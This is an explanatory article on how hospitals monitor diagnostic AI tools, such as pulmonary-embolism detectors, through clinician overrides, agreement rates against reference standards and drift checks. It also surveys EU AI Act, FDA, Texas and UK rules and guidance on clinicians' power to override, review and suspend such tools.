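# Clinician override and agreement monitoring in diagnostic AI

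## How a diagnostic AI tool, a clinician and the true diagnosis are compared

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses data about a patient, very often an image, and reports a finding, such as a clot, a lung nodule or a probable case of sepsis. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* dates computer-aided detection of breast cancer to the 1990s and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more AI tools in radiology than in any other specialty. Most of the evidence on how such tools perform in hospitals also comes from radiology, and applying it to sepsis alerts or pathology slides requires some care.

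Hospitals rely on two safeguards against errors by a diagnostic AI tool. The first is that clinicians may disregard the tool's output. A final decision that differs from the output, in either direction, is called an override. The second is that the hospital can compare the tool's outputs with the diagnoses that turn out to be correct. This comparison is part of post-deployment monitoring, the checks that the hospital runs itself, separate from the manufacturer's surveillance of its product. The safeguards work if clinicians override the tool when they should and the comparison reveals any decline in the tool's accuracy.

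Answering either question requires the tool's result, the clinician's diagnosis and the true diagnosis for each patient. Following a single scan shows where each comes from and how easily the true diagnosis can be missing.

### One scan, from the scanner to the signed report

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. A doctor who suspects one orders a CT pulmonary angiogram, a scan with a contrast dye that turns the blood vessels bright white. A clot shows up as a dark gap in a white vessel, somewhere in hundreds of cross-sectional images.

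*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 117,063 of these scans at a large academic health system that installed an FDA-cleared AI platform partway through the period. The algorithm processes each scan as it enters the reading queue and returns a yes or a no. If the result is yes, the platform moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. If the result is no, the scan keeps its place and is marked with a grey indicator. A radiologist then reads the scan, drafts a report and signs it. When a trainee reads the scan first, a senior (attending) radiologist reviews the reading and signs.

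The radiologist overrides the AI by signing a diagnosis of "no clot" on a scan the AI flagged, or of a clot on a scan it did not flag. In this health system, the two kinds of override together made up 3.3% of scans. In the remaining cases, the AI and the radiologist agree that there is a clot or that there is none.

Radiologists do not always see the AI's flag before they start reading a case. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the case was already open. The median radiologist moved the pointer over the AI's key image in only 32% of notifications. A radiologist who signs "no clot" despite an orange alert could therefore have studied the flag and rejected it, or barely glanced at it. Both count as overrides, but only a considered rejection provides the intended safeguard.

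### The records an override leaves

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to reconstruct the overrides from hospital and vendor records. The hospital had the scans, the reports and the radiologists' names. The vendor had the AI's answers, the radiologists' interactions with the alerts, and the times when they opened, drafted and signed each report. The researchers used software to extract diagnoses from the report text and matched radiologists' names across several databases to identify who had disagreed with the AI and on which scans.

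A fixed field in the report makes this easier. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical centre where each report had a pick list for pulmonary embolism, with the options positive, negative and indeterminate. Someone still has to decide how to count the indeterminate reports. Thompson and colleagues counted theirs, 481 of 11,252 scans, as not positive. Under that rule, an AI flag on one of those scans would count as a disagreement even though the radiologist had not called the scan negative.

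IHE, a body that writes technical rules for exchanging health data, published *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) as a trial standard for recording assessments of AI results. An assessor marks each result as accepted, modified or rejected, or adds one that the AI missed. Separate codes cover results that the assessor could not judge and results that nobody assessed. The image archive hides rejected results from ordinary clinical view but keeps them for quality staff. IHE left open whether to grade rejections by severity, so for now a slightly misplaced measurement and a falsely reported clot can receive the same mark.

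Actual practice is less consistent. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its own use, mostly to outline or measure organs. Radiologists press a button to accept, rework or reject the output of four of them, and imaging specialists correct the output of another four. Staff look at the results of the remaining nine, but the system records no formal response. A "reject" at Mayo typically means that the images were too noisy to measure, not that a diagnosis was wrong.

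The records used for comparison can also lack early readings and tool outputs. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) specifies that the American College of Radiology's registry for AI results accepts only reports with final status, so it would not record a trainee's first reading or any change of mind after the alert. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* evaluated a tool that looks for clots on scans ordered for other reasons. The algorithm had not analysed 21.3% of the eligible scans. Its sensitivity, the share of real clots that it flagged, was 65.6% on the scans it analysed and 60.0% on all eligible scans. A hospital that records a missing output as a negative result will misjudge both the tool and the clinician.

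### Tools that sort, tools that mark, tools that diagnose

What an override amounts to depends on what the tool is for.

Triage tools move scans with a probable urgent finding up the reading queue, and a radiologist still reads the rest. Thompson and colleagues counted eight such tools with FDA clearance for pulmonary embolism. The formal output is a place in the queue, so a radiologist who finds no clot on a prioritised scan has not, strictly, overruled a diagnosis. In practice the distinction is less clear, because an orange alert with a heat map looks much like a diagnostic opinion.

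Detection tools mark individual findings on an image, such as each suspected nodule in a lung. On one scan, a radiologist may accept two marks, delete a third and add another. Agreement then has to be counted finding by finding, because comparing whole scans can hide these differences. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, found frequent disagreement between an FDA-cleared nodule tool and radiologists' reports. The tool and the radiologist can disagree about whether a nodule is present, how many there are and how to classify them.

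Autonomous tools make the diagnosis themselves. The National Academy of Medicine's example is IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes). If no clinician reads the same image, routine care produces no second diagnosis to compare with the tool's, so the hospital has to arrange one.

### Ten thousand scans

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 10,000 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, 15% of the patients have a clot, and the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

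| | Clot present | No clot | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI flags a clot | 1,350 true positives | 425 false alarms | 1,775 |
| AI does not flag a clot | 150 misses | 8,075 true negatives | 8,225 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

The standard measures are ratios of these cells:

- Prevalence is the share of scans with the condition: 1,500 / 10,000 = 15%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real clots that the tool flags: 1,350 / 1,500 = 90%.
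- Specificity is the share of clot-free scans that the tool leaves unflagged: 8,075 / 8,500 = 95%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 1,350 / 1,775, or about 76%.
- Concordance is the share of all scans on which the tool's answer matches some other answer. Against a perfect reader, who is always right, it is (1,350 + 8,075) / 10,000 = 94.25%. The discrepancy rate is the rest, 5.75%.

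The example's numbers are close to real ones. Thompson and colleagues found a prevalence of 15.0%, and the tool at their centre had a reported sensitivity of 90.6% and specificity of 89.9%, so the example slightly understates the tool's false alarms.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on who gets scanned. With prevalence p, it equals

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

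In Goldsmith-Pinkham's health system, where radiologists diagnosed a clot on 10.2% of scans, about 67% of the same tool's flags would be correct. With no change to the tool, the figure would be 83% at a prevalence of 21.6%, which another group found in patients with suspected clots.

A tool's concordance with a reader who is always correct is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity, where p is the prevalence of clots. At 15% prevalence, 85% of scans are clot-free, so a tool with high specificity can miss many clots and still agree with that reader on most scans.

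*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared the AI's and radiologists' answers with a reference standard at three centres. The AI alone made 43 errors, mostly false alarms (36), and radiologists alone made 29, mostly misses (17). Radiologists and AI in combination made seven errors.

### What stands in for the truth

A reference standard, or ground truth, is the best available answer to whether the patient had the condition. Hospitals can use several standards, and the better ones tend to be slow, expensive or available for few patients. The order below is a rule of thumb.

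| Reference standard | Reliability | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology (biopsy, surgery, autopsy) | Highest, if the sample comes from the right place | Days to weeks | High, and only some patients have the procedure |
| Outcome (the later course of the illness) | High where the disease runs a distinctive course, lower where treatment alters it | Weeks to years | Low if records are linked, otherwise high |
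| Expert panel | Fairly high, but limited by what the image shows | Days to months | High, in specialists' time |
| Follow-up imaging | Moderate, since the disease may have changed between scans | Days to months | Moderate, and few patients return |
| Routine report | Lowest: usually one reading, often with the AI output in view | Hours | Almost nothing |

This order doesn't suit every disease. For a lung clot, tissue is rarely available without an autopsy. The patient's outcome is also a weak guide to whether there was a clot, because most patients with one survive, treated or not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite mortality above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. An expert panel is probably the best standard a hospital can get.

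Follow-up scans provide only limited evidence of whether the first diagnosis was correct. Of 35,896 patients with an AI-assisted first scan, only 3.8% had another within 30 days, and they are hardly a random sample. Among returning patients whose first scan both the AI and the radiologist had classified as positive, only 36.1% had a second scan that both classified as positive. Some of the first results may have been wrong, but treated clots can also dissolve, so a negative second scan does not prove an initial error.

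The remaining option is the routine report, which every scan has. IHE acknowledges that the reference standard will often be a practitioner's own judgement, given directly or taken from the final report. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* shows how much this matters. It compared an AI algorithm with the original reports on 3,316 scans. Where the two conflicted, two readers reviewed the scan again, and an experienced chest radiologist resolved their disagreements. This kind of expert review, which decides which of two conflicting answers is right, is called adjudication. After adjudication, 717 patients were positive. The AI had missed 23 of them and the radiologists 60. The AI had also raised two false alarms and the radiologists nine.

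If the AI is scored against the radiologists' reports instead, the 60 clots that the radiologists missed count as false alarms, along with the AI's two real ones. Of these 62 apparent false alarms, 60 would be correct diagnoses. Even the adjudicated count slightly overstates the accuracy of both, because nobody looked again at scans on which they agreed, and a clot that both missed is still counted as a negative. The AI can also miss cases that radiologists catch. In a study of more than 32,000 scans covered by the trade magazine RT, the software missed 15% of confirmed cases, and radiologists caught them. A hospital can't tell from a disagreement alone whether the AI or the radiologist is right.

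### How a tool that worked can stop working

A diagnostic AI tool can be accurate when released and become less accurate over time, even if nobody changes it. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, drawing on an expert group convened by the UK medicines and devices regulator. They use X for a model's inputs and y for the diagnosis.

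Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, P(X), which may or may not affect accuracy. New scanners, new imaging protocols and new kinds of patients cause it. In the health system Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, emergency departments supplied 56% of the scans before the AI was introduced and 75% afterwards. This large shift in who gets scanned does not by itself show whether the tool's accuracy changed.

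Rotalinti and colleagues also count a change in disease prevalence, P(y), as data drift. Thompson and colleagues found that the share of scans that were positive rose from 13.3% to 16.2% between their two study periods. For the tool in the 10,000-scan example, a rise of that size would raise the positive predictive value from 73% to 78%, so a hospital that tracked only this value would record an improvement even though the tool was no better.

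Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and diagnosis, P(y|X). If an expert committee lowers the level of HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose) at which doctors diagnose diabetes, some blood results will lead to a different diagnosis than before, and a model trained on the old threshold will be wrong about patients it used to get right. A milder drift could happen with lung clots. *New Framework Launches to Improve Pulmonary Embolism Patient Care* (RSNA, 2026) announces a common scheme for diagnosing and classifying them. If radiologists report borderline cases differently under this scheme, the diagnoses against which hospitals score their tools will change.

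Performance drift is a change in the deployed tool's accuracy against the reference standard, and it is the kind of drift that harms patients. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective breast-screening evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, in which a software update to the mammography equipment subtly changed the images. The AI model stayed the same, but it marked women for recall at three times the previous rate. The cause here was data drift, but shifts in the inputs, in prevalence or in the definition of the disease can all reduce accuracy in a similar way, so the cause cannot be identified from the fall in accuracy alone.

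If a hospital had been using that tool live and checking it only against the radiologists' reports, the extra false alarms would have shown up as extra overrides, provided that the radiologists kept rejecting them. If the radiologists had started accepting them, agreement would have stayed high while accuracy fell.

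## What law and guidance say about the clinician's power to override

Radiologists can keep rejecting a faulty tool's false alarms only if the software allows it and the hospital supports their decision. The law addresses this indirectly. The European Union requires manufacturers to build tools that people can override. In US federal law, the clinician's independent judgement is one test of which software to regulate, and Texas requires clinicians to review the records that AI creates.

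### The override in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, called providers, and the organisations that use them, called deployers. For a diagnostic tool, these are usually the manufacturer and the hospital.

Article 14 binds the manufacturer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. The manufacturer can build the means of oversight into the product, specify measures for the hospital to put in place, or do both. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

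- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

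The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list, so manufacturers have some room to argue about how much of the list applies to a given tool. The wording on automation bias is also rather weak, because clinicians must be able to stay aware of the bias but manufacturers don't have to show that clinicians resist it.

With a triage tool such as the one for lung clots, a radiologist who signs "no clot" on a flagged scan corrects the diagnosis but doesn't undo the reordering, which has already made other patients wait a little longer. If the tool misses a clot, nobody can override the result until a radiologist opens the case. Because overruling single outputs can't correct everything a triage tool does, someone also needs to be able to switch it off.

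When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for diagnosis, so one radiologist is enough.

None of this strictly gives the clinician a right to override the tool. A hospital could buy a fully compliant tool and then forbid its staff to disagree with it. The European Commission's *Article 26* closes most of this gap by requiring hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A radiologist who is forbidden to overrule the tool lacks that authority. But hospitals can still organise their own staff, so they could assign oversight to the radiologist reading the scan, a head of department or a committee.

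Article 26 treats stopping a tool as a duty of the organisation. If a hospital has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the manufacturer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months. (The article contains monitoring duties too, which belong with the other monitoring rules.)

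### When the European rules start

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the starting date at 2 August 2028 for AI that counts as high-risk because it is a product covered by existing EU safety law or a safety component of one. That includes medical devices that need a third-party assessment before sale. Under the earlier timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late.

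Hospitals already have one duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though under the Omnibus they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a list of products to which most of the AI Act's requirements don't directly apply. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's commentary *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Council and the Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them where they were. The final Omnibus text matches that account, since it moves only machinery. The issue may return, because the proposal is part of a wider revision of the device rules, which the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects that revision to become the main forum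 for deciding how the device rules and the AI Act fit together.

Even with medical devices still covered, the Omnibus contains two provisions that could leave many tools outside Article 14 in practice.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt further rules specifying where device law that offers equal or better protection may take precedence over the Act's requirements. These rules can apply only to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so they could narrow the manufacturer's duty to make a tool overridable, but they can't change the hospital's duty under Article 26 to give overseers authority.

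The other provision is a grace period for older products, and it may matter more. A manufacturer that lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A clot-detection tool first sold in 2027 could therefore be sold to a new hospital in 2029 without having to meet Article 14. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, so the hospital wouldn't have Article 26 duties for that tool either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and that deadline would apply to systems intended for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

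A significant redesign ends the exemption. A manufacturer that substantially reworks a model because its accuracy has drifted may therefore have to bring the whole product into compliance, which gives it an incentive to leave the model alone and keep the exemption.

### The American exemption for software that a clinician can check

In the United States, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. As FDA explains in its slides on the law, software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

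1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or make recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

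The fourth criterion bears most directly on override. The reasoning seems to be that a doctor who can see and check why the software recommends something already provides a safeguard, so the regulator has less need to. But the criterion concerns what the software is for, so a program can satisfy it even if most of its users accept every recommendation without looking at the basis.

Software that reads scans fails the first criterion, so the fourth never applies. On an archived page, *Is the Software Function Intended to Provide Clinical Decision Support?*, FDA explains that interpreting the clinical implications of an image counts as processing or analysing it. FDA also defines medical images broadly, to include any image acquired for a medical purpose, whatever the equipment. A lung-clot tool therefore remains a device, however easily a radiologist can check its heat map.

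Outside imaging, the answer depends on the data the software uses. FDA takes "pattern" to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. A sepsis alert that continuously analyses a heart monitor's signal would probably fail the first criterion. A sepsis alert that uses typed notes and past diagnoses might pass it, and would then have to let doctors check the basis for its alerts.

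FDA revised its guidance on these criteria twice in January 2026. A 6 January version replaced the 2022 guidance, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced that version on 29 January. FDA's commissioner presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Two law firms, however, saw less change in the 6 January version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

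According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), FDA will ease its enforcement of device requirements for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. A single answer gives a doctor less to weigh than a list of possibilities, so the change relies somewhat more on the doctor to check the software's output. Image-reading tools are still regulated, because the first criterion is in the statute and guidance can't remove it.

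### Texas and the duty to review

States can regulate the clinician directly, as Texas has done. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since 1 September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the particular use, and they review all records created with AI in a way that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell their patients that they use AI for this purpose. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* notes that a second law from the same session also requires disclosure.

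The Texas Legislature made the bill less strict before passing it. The original version required practitioners to review all information from the AI to ensure that it was accurate for the patient before entering it in the record. The enacted version refers to records and to the medical board's standards, and omits the explicit duty to ensure accuracy.

This leaves some doubt about how the statute applies to radiology. If an AI program drafts a report, the radiologist clearly has to review it. If the program only shows an orange alert and the radiologist dictates the report, it's harder to say that AI created the record. The radiologist would still have to disclose the use of AI for diagnosis, but the statute might not require them to review the alert.

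The Texas attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one, with a higher ceiling for using protected health information for financial gain. After three violations, the relevant agency may also discipline the practitioner as if for a breach of licensing law. A doctor who reviews the record properly but still gets the diagnosis wrong hasn't violated the statute, so these penalties don't apply.

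### Permission, review and responsibility

These laws address separately whether a clinician may override the tool, whether the clinician must examine its output, and who is responsible for the result, though people often confuse these questions.

| Provision | Power to override | Duty to review each output | Responsibility for a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The manufacturer must make it possible | None for diagnosis | Not covered |
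| AI Act, Article 26 | The hospital must give overseers authority | None for each case | Not covered |
| US exemption for decision support | Only indirectly: clinicians must be able to check the basis | None | Not covered |
| Texas S.B. 1188 | Not covered | Yes, for records created with AI | Not covered, beyond penalties for breaking the statute |

Suppose a radiologist signs "no clot" on a scan the tool had flagged, and the patient comes back a week later with a large clot. The radiologist had the power to override, but may have used it without looking closely at the flag. None of the provisions in the table assigns blame for the missed clot, which leaves the matter to malpractice law and professional discipline.

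The reverse case, in which a radiologist accepts a flag they think is wrong, gets less attention. The patient may then take blood thinners for a clot that was never there. The radiologist has complied with a duty to review but has not used the power to override, so the decision looks like agreement in the hospital's records.

### Why a formal power may not be enough

An override protects patients only if the clinician can use it well. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who say the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. They argue that hospitals have to plan for these conditions from procurement through to the tool's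 retirement, because individual clinicians can't create them by being vigilant.

The AI Act covers three of these conditions fairly well. Article 14 covers knowledge and the practical ability to intervene, and Article 26 covers authority. The Act is weaker on time, which is probably what a radiologist with a full reading queue lacks most. The only words in either article that could cover time are "the necessary support", and a hospital could read those as a training course and a telephone number.

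A clinician's authority to override can also exist mainly on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations asked to show human oversight under Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it suffices. Although the article concerns smaller companies in general, a hospital might do the same. The chart would show who outranks whom, but not whether a junior doctor on a night shift can reject a flag without trouble.

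*Clinician in the loop*, a 2026 analysis in *The BMJ* by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, calls clinician oversight a flawed solution. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable for it.

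I think the important feature of this example is the imbalance.

A doctor can have full legal power to override a diagnostic tool and still have good reasons not to reject a false alarm. Rejecting it takes immediate work and carries a personal risk later, while accepting it has little effect on the doctor and harms the patient. The incentives probably favor overriding when a tool misses disease, since a doctor who suspects cancer despite a negative result can order another test and will rarely face criticism for it. If so, clinicians would correct a tool's misses more readily than its false alarms.

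The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also object in the BMJ that this makes doctors the final guarantors of systems they didn't build and often can't inspect, and shifts responsibility for safety away from developers. Their argument depends on the empirical claim that busy clinicians can't reliably detect a complex system's errors. Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice can test this claim.

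The best reply is that the clinician knows things about the patient that the tool does not. The endocrinologist has examined the patient and may know that the nodule has looked the same for ten years, while the tool may have only the ultrasound image. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a version of this argument by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They note that guidelines and trials reflect the populations that researchers studied, and real patients often fall outside them because of other illnesses, social circumstances or different goals. Departing from the technically correct answer is then often good medicine, and they want the clinician to be accountable for that decision, because someone who is accountable for the outcome weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

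This is a strong argument for leaving the final decision with the clinician, but a weaker one for relying on the clinician to catch the tool's mistakes. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, and they argue mostly from the decisions that follow a diagnosis. Judging whether a grey patch on a CT scan is a clot or an artefact is different because it depends mainly on the image. The patient's history helps a little, but the radiologist may get no more information from the image than the software does.

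Parsons and Rodman also write that a clinician truly owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. This condition brings their position closer to the critics' than it first appears. A radiologist who has a stake in the outcome but signs without having had time to think does not meet it.

### What a hospital's override policy would have to settle

The law leaves so much open that a hospital has to decide the details itself. A workable policy would cover at least four matters.

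**Who may override.** The simplest rule is that the clinician who signs the diagnosis may overrule the tool's output, positive or negative, without anyone's permission. The policy should also require the hospital to keep both decisions when a trainee rejects a flag and the senior radiologist restores it, because the final report alone would show only agreement with the tool. For an autonomous tool, where no clinician reads the image, the policy has to name someone who can request a human reading.

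Recording why clinicians override the tool helps identify what is going wrong. "Motion artefact" repeated forty times in a month points to a different problem from "old clot, already treated". But each required explanation adds to the burden that Toro-Tobon describes, and clinicians would learn to agree with the tool to avoid a long form. A short pick list, with free text for unusual cases, is a reasonable compromise. The IHE standard's marks for accepted, modified, rejected and missed results could supply the basic structure. The hospital should ask for a reason both when clinicians reject a flag and when they add a finding the tool missed, so that rejecting a flag doesn't take more effort. An "accepted with doubts" option would also help, because those doubts otherwise go unrecorded.

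Someone other than the clinician who overrode the tool should review the override, with access to later scans, pathology or an expert panel where these exist. The reviewer's task is to find out whether the tool or the clinician was right. The hospital should say clearly that an override that turns out to be wrong is not misconduct in itself, because otherwise the review will discourage clinicians from disagreeing with the tool. The hospital should also keep the records long enough to compare them with outcomes. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is too short for diseases whose outcome takes a year or more to appear.

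**Who may suspend the tool.** Switching off the tool affects every patient in the queue, whereas rejecting one output affects only one, so it makes sense to give these powers to different people. Any clinician should be able to report a suspected fault, and a named person on duty, day or night, should be able to stop the tool without waiting for a committee or the manufacturer. The policy should state what evidence justifies a suspension, who tells the manufacturer and the authorities, and how staff will order the reading queue while the tool is off. It should also state what evidence is needed to bring the tool back and name who decides, which shouldn't be left to someone whose work is slower without it.

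## What hospitals must monitor and what they report doing

A hospital can suspend a tool on good evidence only if someone has been collecting that evidence. European and US law give most of this work to the manufacturer. Hospitals have much lighter legal duties, even though they have the patients, the reports and the pathology results. Professional bodies have tried to fill this gap with guidance.

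### The manufacturer's duties and the hospital's

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The manufacturer must write a plan for this and may build it into the surveillance it already runs under medical device law. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the tool according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the manufacturer. These duties and those on human oversight apply to medical devices from August 2028.

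The manufacturer writes the instructions, so its choices affect what the hospital must monitor. The instructions could require the hospital to compare 200 scans a year with an expert reading. If they only require it to report unexpected behaviour, the hospital could probably comply without ever measuring accuracy. Article 72 allows the manufacturer to use data from hospitals, but it doesn't oblige hospitals to establish the true diagnoses. The manufacturer may therefore have to analyse its tool's performance without a good way to learn which outputs were right.

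The FDA requires American hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but no general FDA rule requires them to check whether a diagnostic tool is still accurate. If the tool misses a clot and the radiologist catches it, the hospital does not have to report the miss.

FDA is still working out its position on the performance of AI devices after sale. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure it in real-world use, including how to detect drift. It has since published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes possible approaches to monitoring, and is taking comments until 19 October 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. In a *PLOS Digital Health* study covered in the same article, only 34 of 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared by December 2025 could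 be linked to a registered prospective trial. For many tools, a hospital's own monitoring may be the first prospective check by anyone outside the company that makes them.

FDA's policy on changes to a tool is firmer. A manufacturer can agree a "predetermined change control plan" with FDA and then make the planned changes without a new application. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* explains that FDA's final guidance of 2025 requires the manufacturer to describe in advance the changes, how it will validate them and their likely impact. The article also warns that evidence for one version of a model doesn't automatically apply to a modified one. A hospital whose tool changes under such a plan needs to know when each change happens and should probably recheck the tool afterwards.

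In Great Britain, regulations in force since 16 June 2025 require manufacturers to run a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk. A separate rule, in force since 1 October 2024, requires hospitals and other providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) mistakenly gives the October date for the manufacturers' regulations.

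Keeping an inventory falls far short of monitoring. Under an NHS standard on clinical risk in health IT, NHS providers are also responsible for making sure that the supplier has adequate surveillance in place. The Royal College of Radiologists lists questions that departments should ask for this purpose, including how the supplier detects drift, whether it revalidates the tool after an update, and whether it collects incidents from all its sites and tells its customers about them.

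### Four steps for a radiology department

The guidance, published in March 2026 after a public consultation, has no legal force of its own but is far more specific than the legislation. Under the guidance, each department should name a person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. It then sets out four steps.

The department begins with the inventory, which by law must list each tool's software company, brand name, current version, year of original installation and the year the current version went into clinical use. The legal duty covers tools for X-rays, CT and mammography but not ultrasound or MRI, though the Royal College of Radiologists suggests listing those as well. A year is rather coarse for tracing drift. If disagreement between the tool and the radiologists jumps in April, and the inventory shows only that the current version dates from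 this year, nobody can tell from it whether the jump came before or after the update, so the exact date is worth recording too.

The second step is to decide what to monitor in three categories: people, process and product. For a tool that detects lung clots, this means checking whether radiologists use the alerts as intended (people), whether the tool analyses every scan it should and returns the result promptly (process), and how accurate the algorithm is (product).

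A hypothetical case in the guidance shows why monitoring accuracy isn't enough. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's head scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming that the AI triage tool will move the scan up the queue. The tool isn't approved for children, so the scan, which shows bleeding inside the skull, waits several hours. An audit of the tool's accuracy in adults would have found nothing wrong. The department keeps using the tool for adults and moves all children's head scans to the top of the queue.

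The third step is data collection. The Royal College of Radiologists says departments should regularly audit the AI's outputs against a reference standard, measure how often the AI and the humans disagree, compare results across scanners, and watch for changes in the patients and in the prevalence of disease. They should also look for patterns in the errors, such as a type of abnormality that the tool keeps missing, and track the tool's effect on later scans and referrals.

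The first two items on this list can be the same measurement. The guidance recommends pathology or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard but also allows the radiologist's report. If a department audits the AI against the report, the AI's measured error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the radiologist.

The last step is to act. Staff should report adverse incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) rather than rely on the manufacturer to do it. An adverse incident is one that caused or almost caused an injury, or affected the diagnosis or treatment a person could receive. If the tool's performance changes, the department should ask the supplier why, since the model may need recalibrating or retraining. The department should also discuss the errors at its regular learning meetings and share its findings with other NHS hospitals.

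This reporting route suits a single bad event better than a slow decline. Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% over a year. Each extra miss looks like the misses the tool always made, and if radiologists catch most of them, there may never be an incident anyone thinks worth reporting. Hospitals have to find this sort of decline through periodic audits.

Under the guidance, each department sets its own audit frequency, sample size and thresholds for action, in proportion to the clinical risk. A rise in disagreement or a fall in sensitivity might lead to closer monitoring, extra sampling or temporary suspension of the tool. Between full audits, a department can watch indirect signs such as the share of images the tool flags.

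### An audit for collapsed lungs

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example protocol for a tool that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The department first audits the tool in silent mode, with its output hidden from clinicians, and repeats the audit once the tool is live.

The protocol has a simple version and a thorough one. In the simple version, staff review the image and report for every X-ray the AI flagged over some period, then calculate the positive predictive value. They also check whether emergency doctors had recognised the pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrived. The work is manageable because the tool flags relatively few X-rays. But staff don't review the unflagged X-rays, so this version can't measure how many cases the tool misses.

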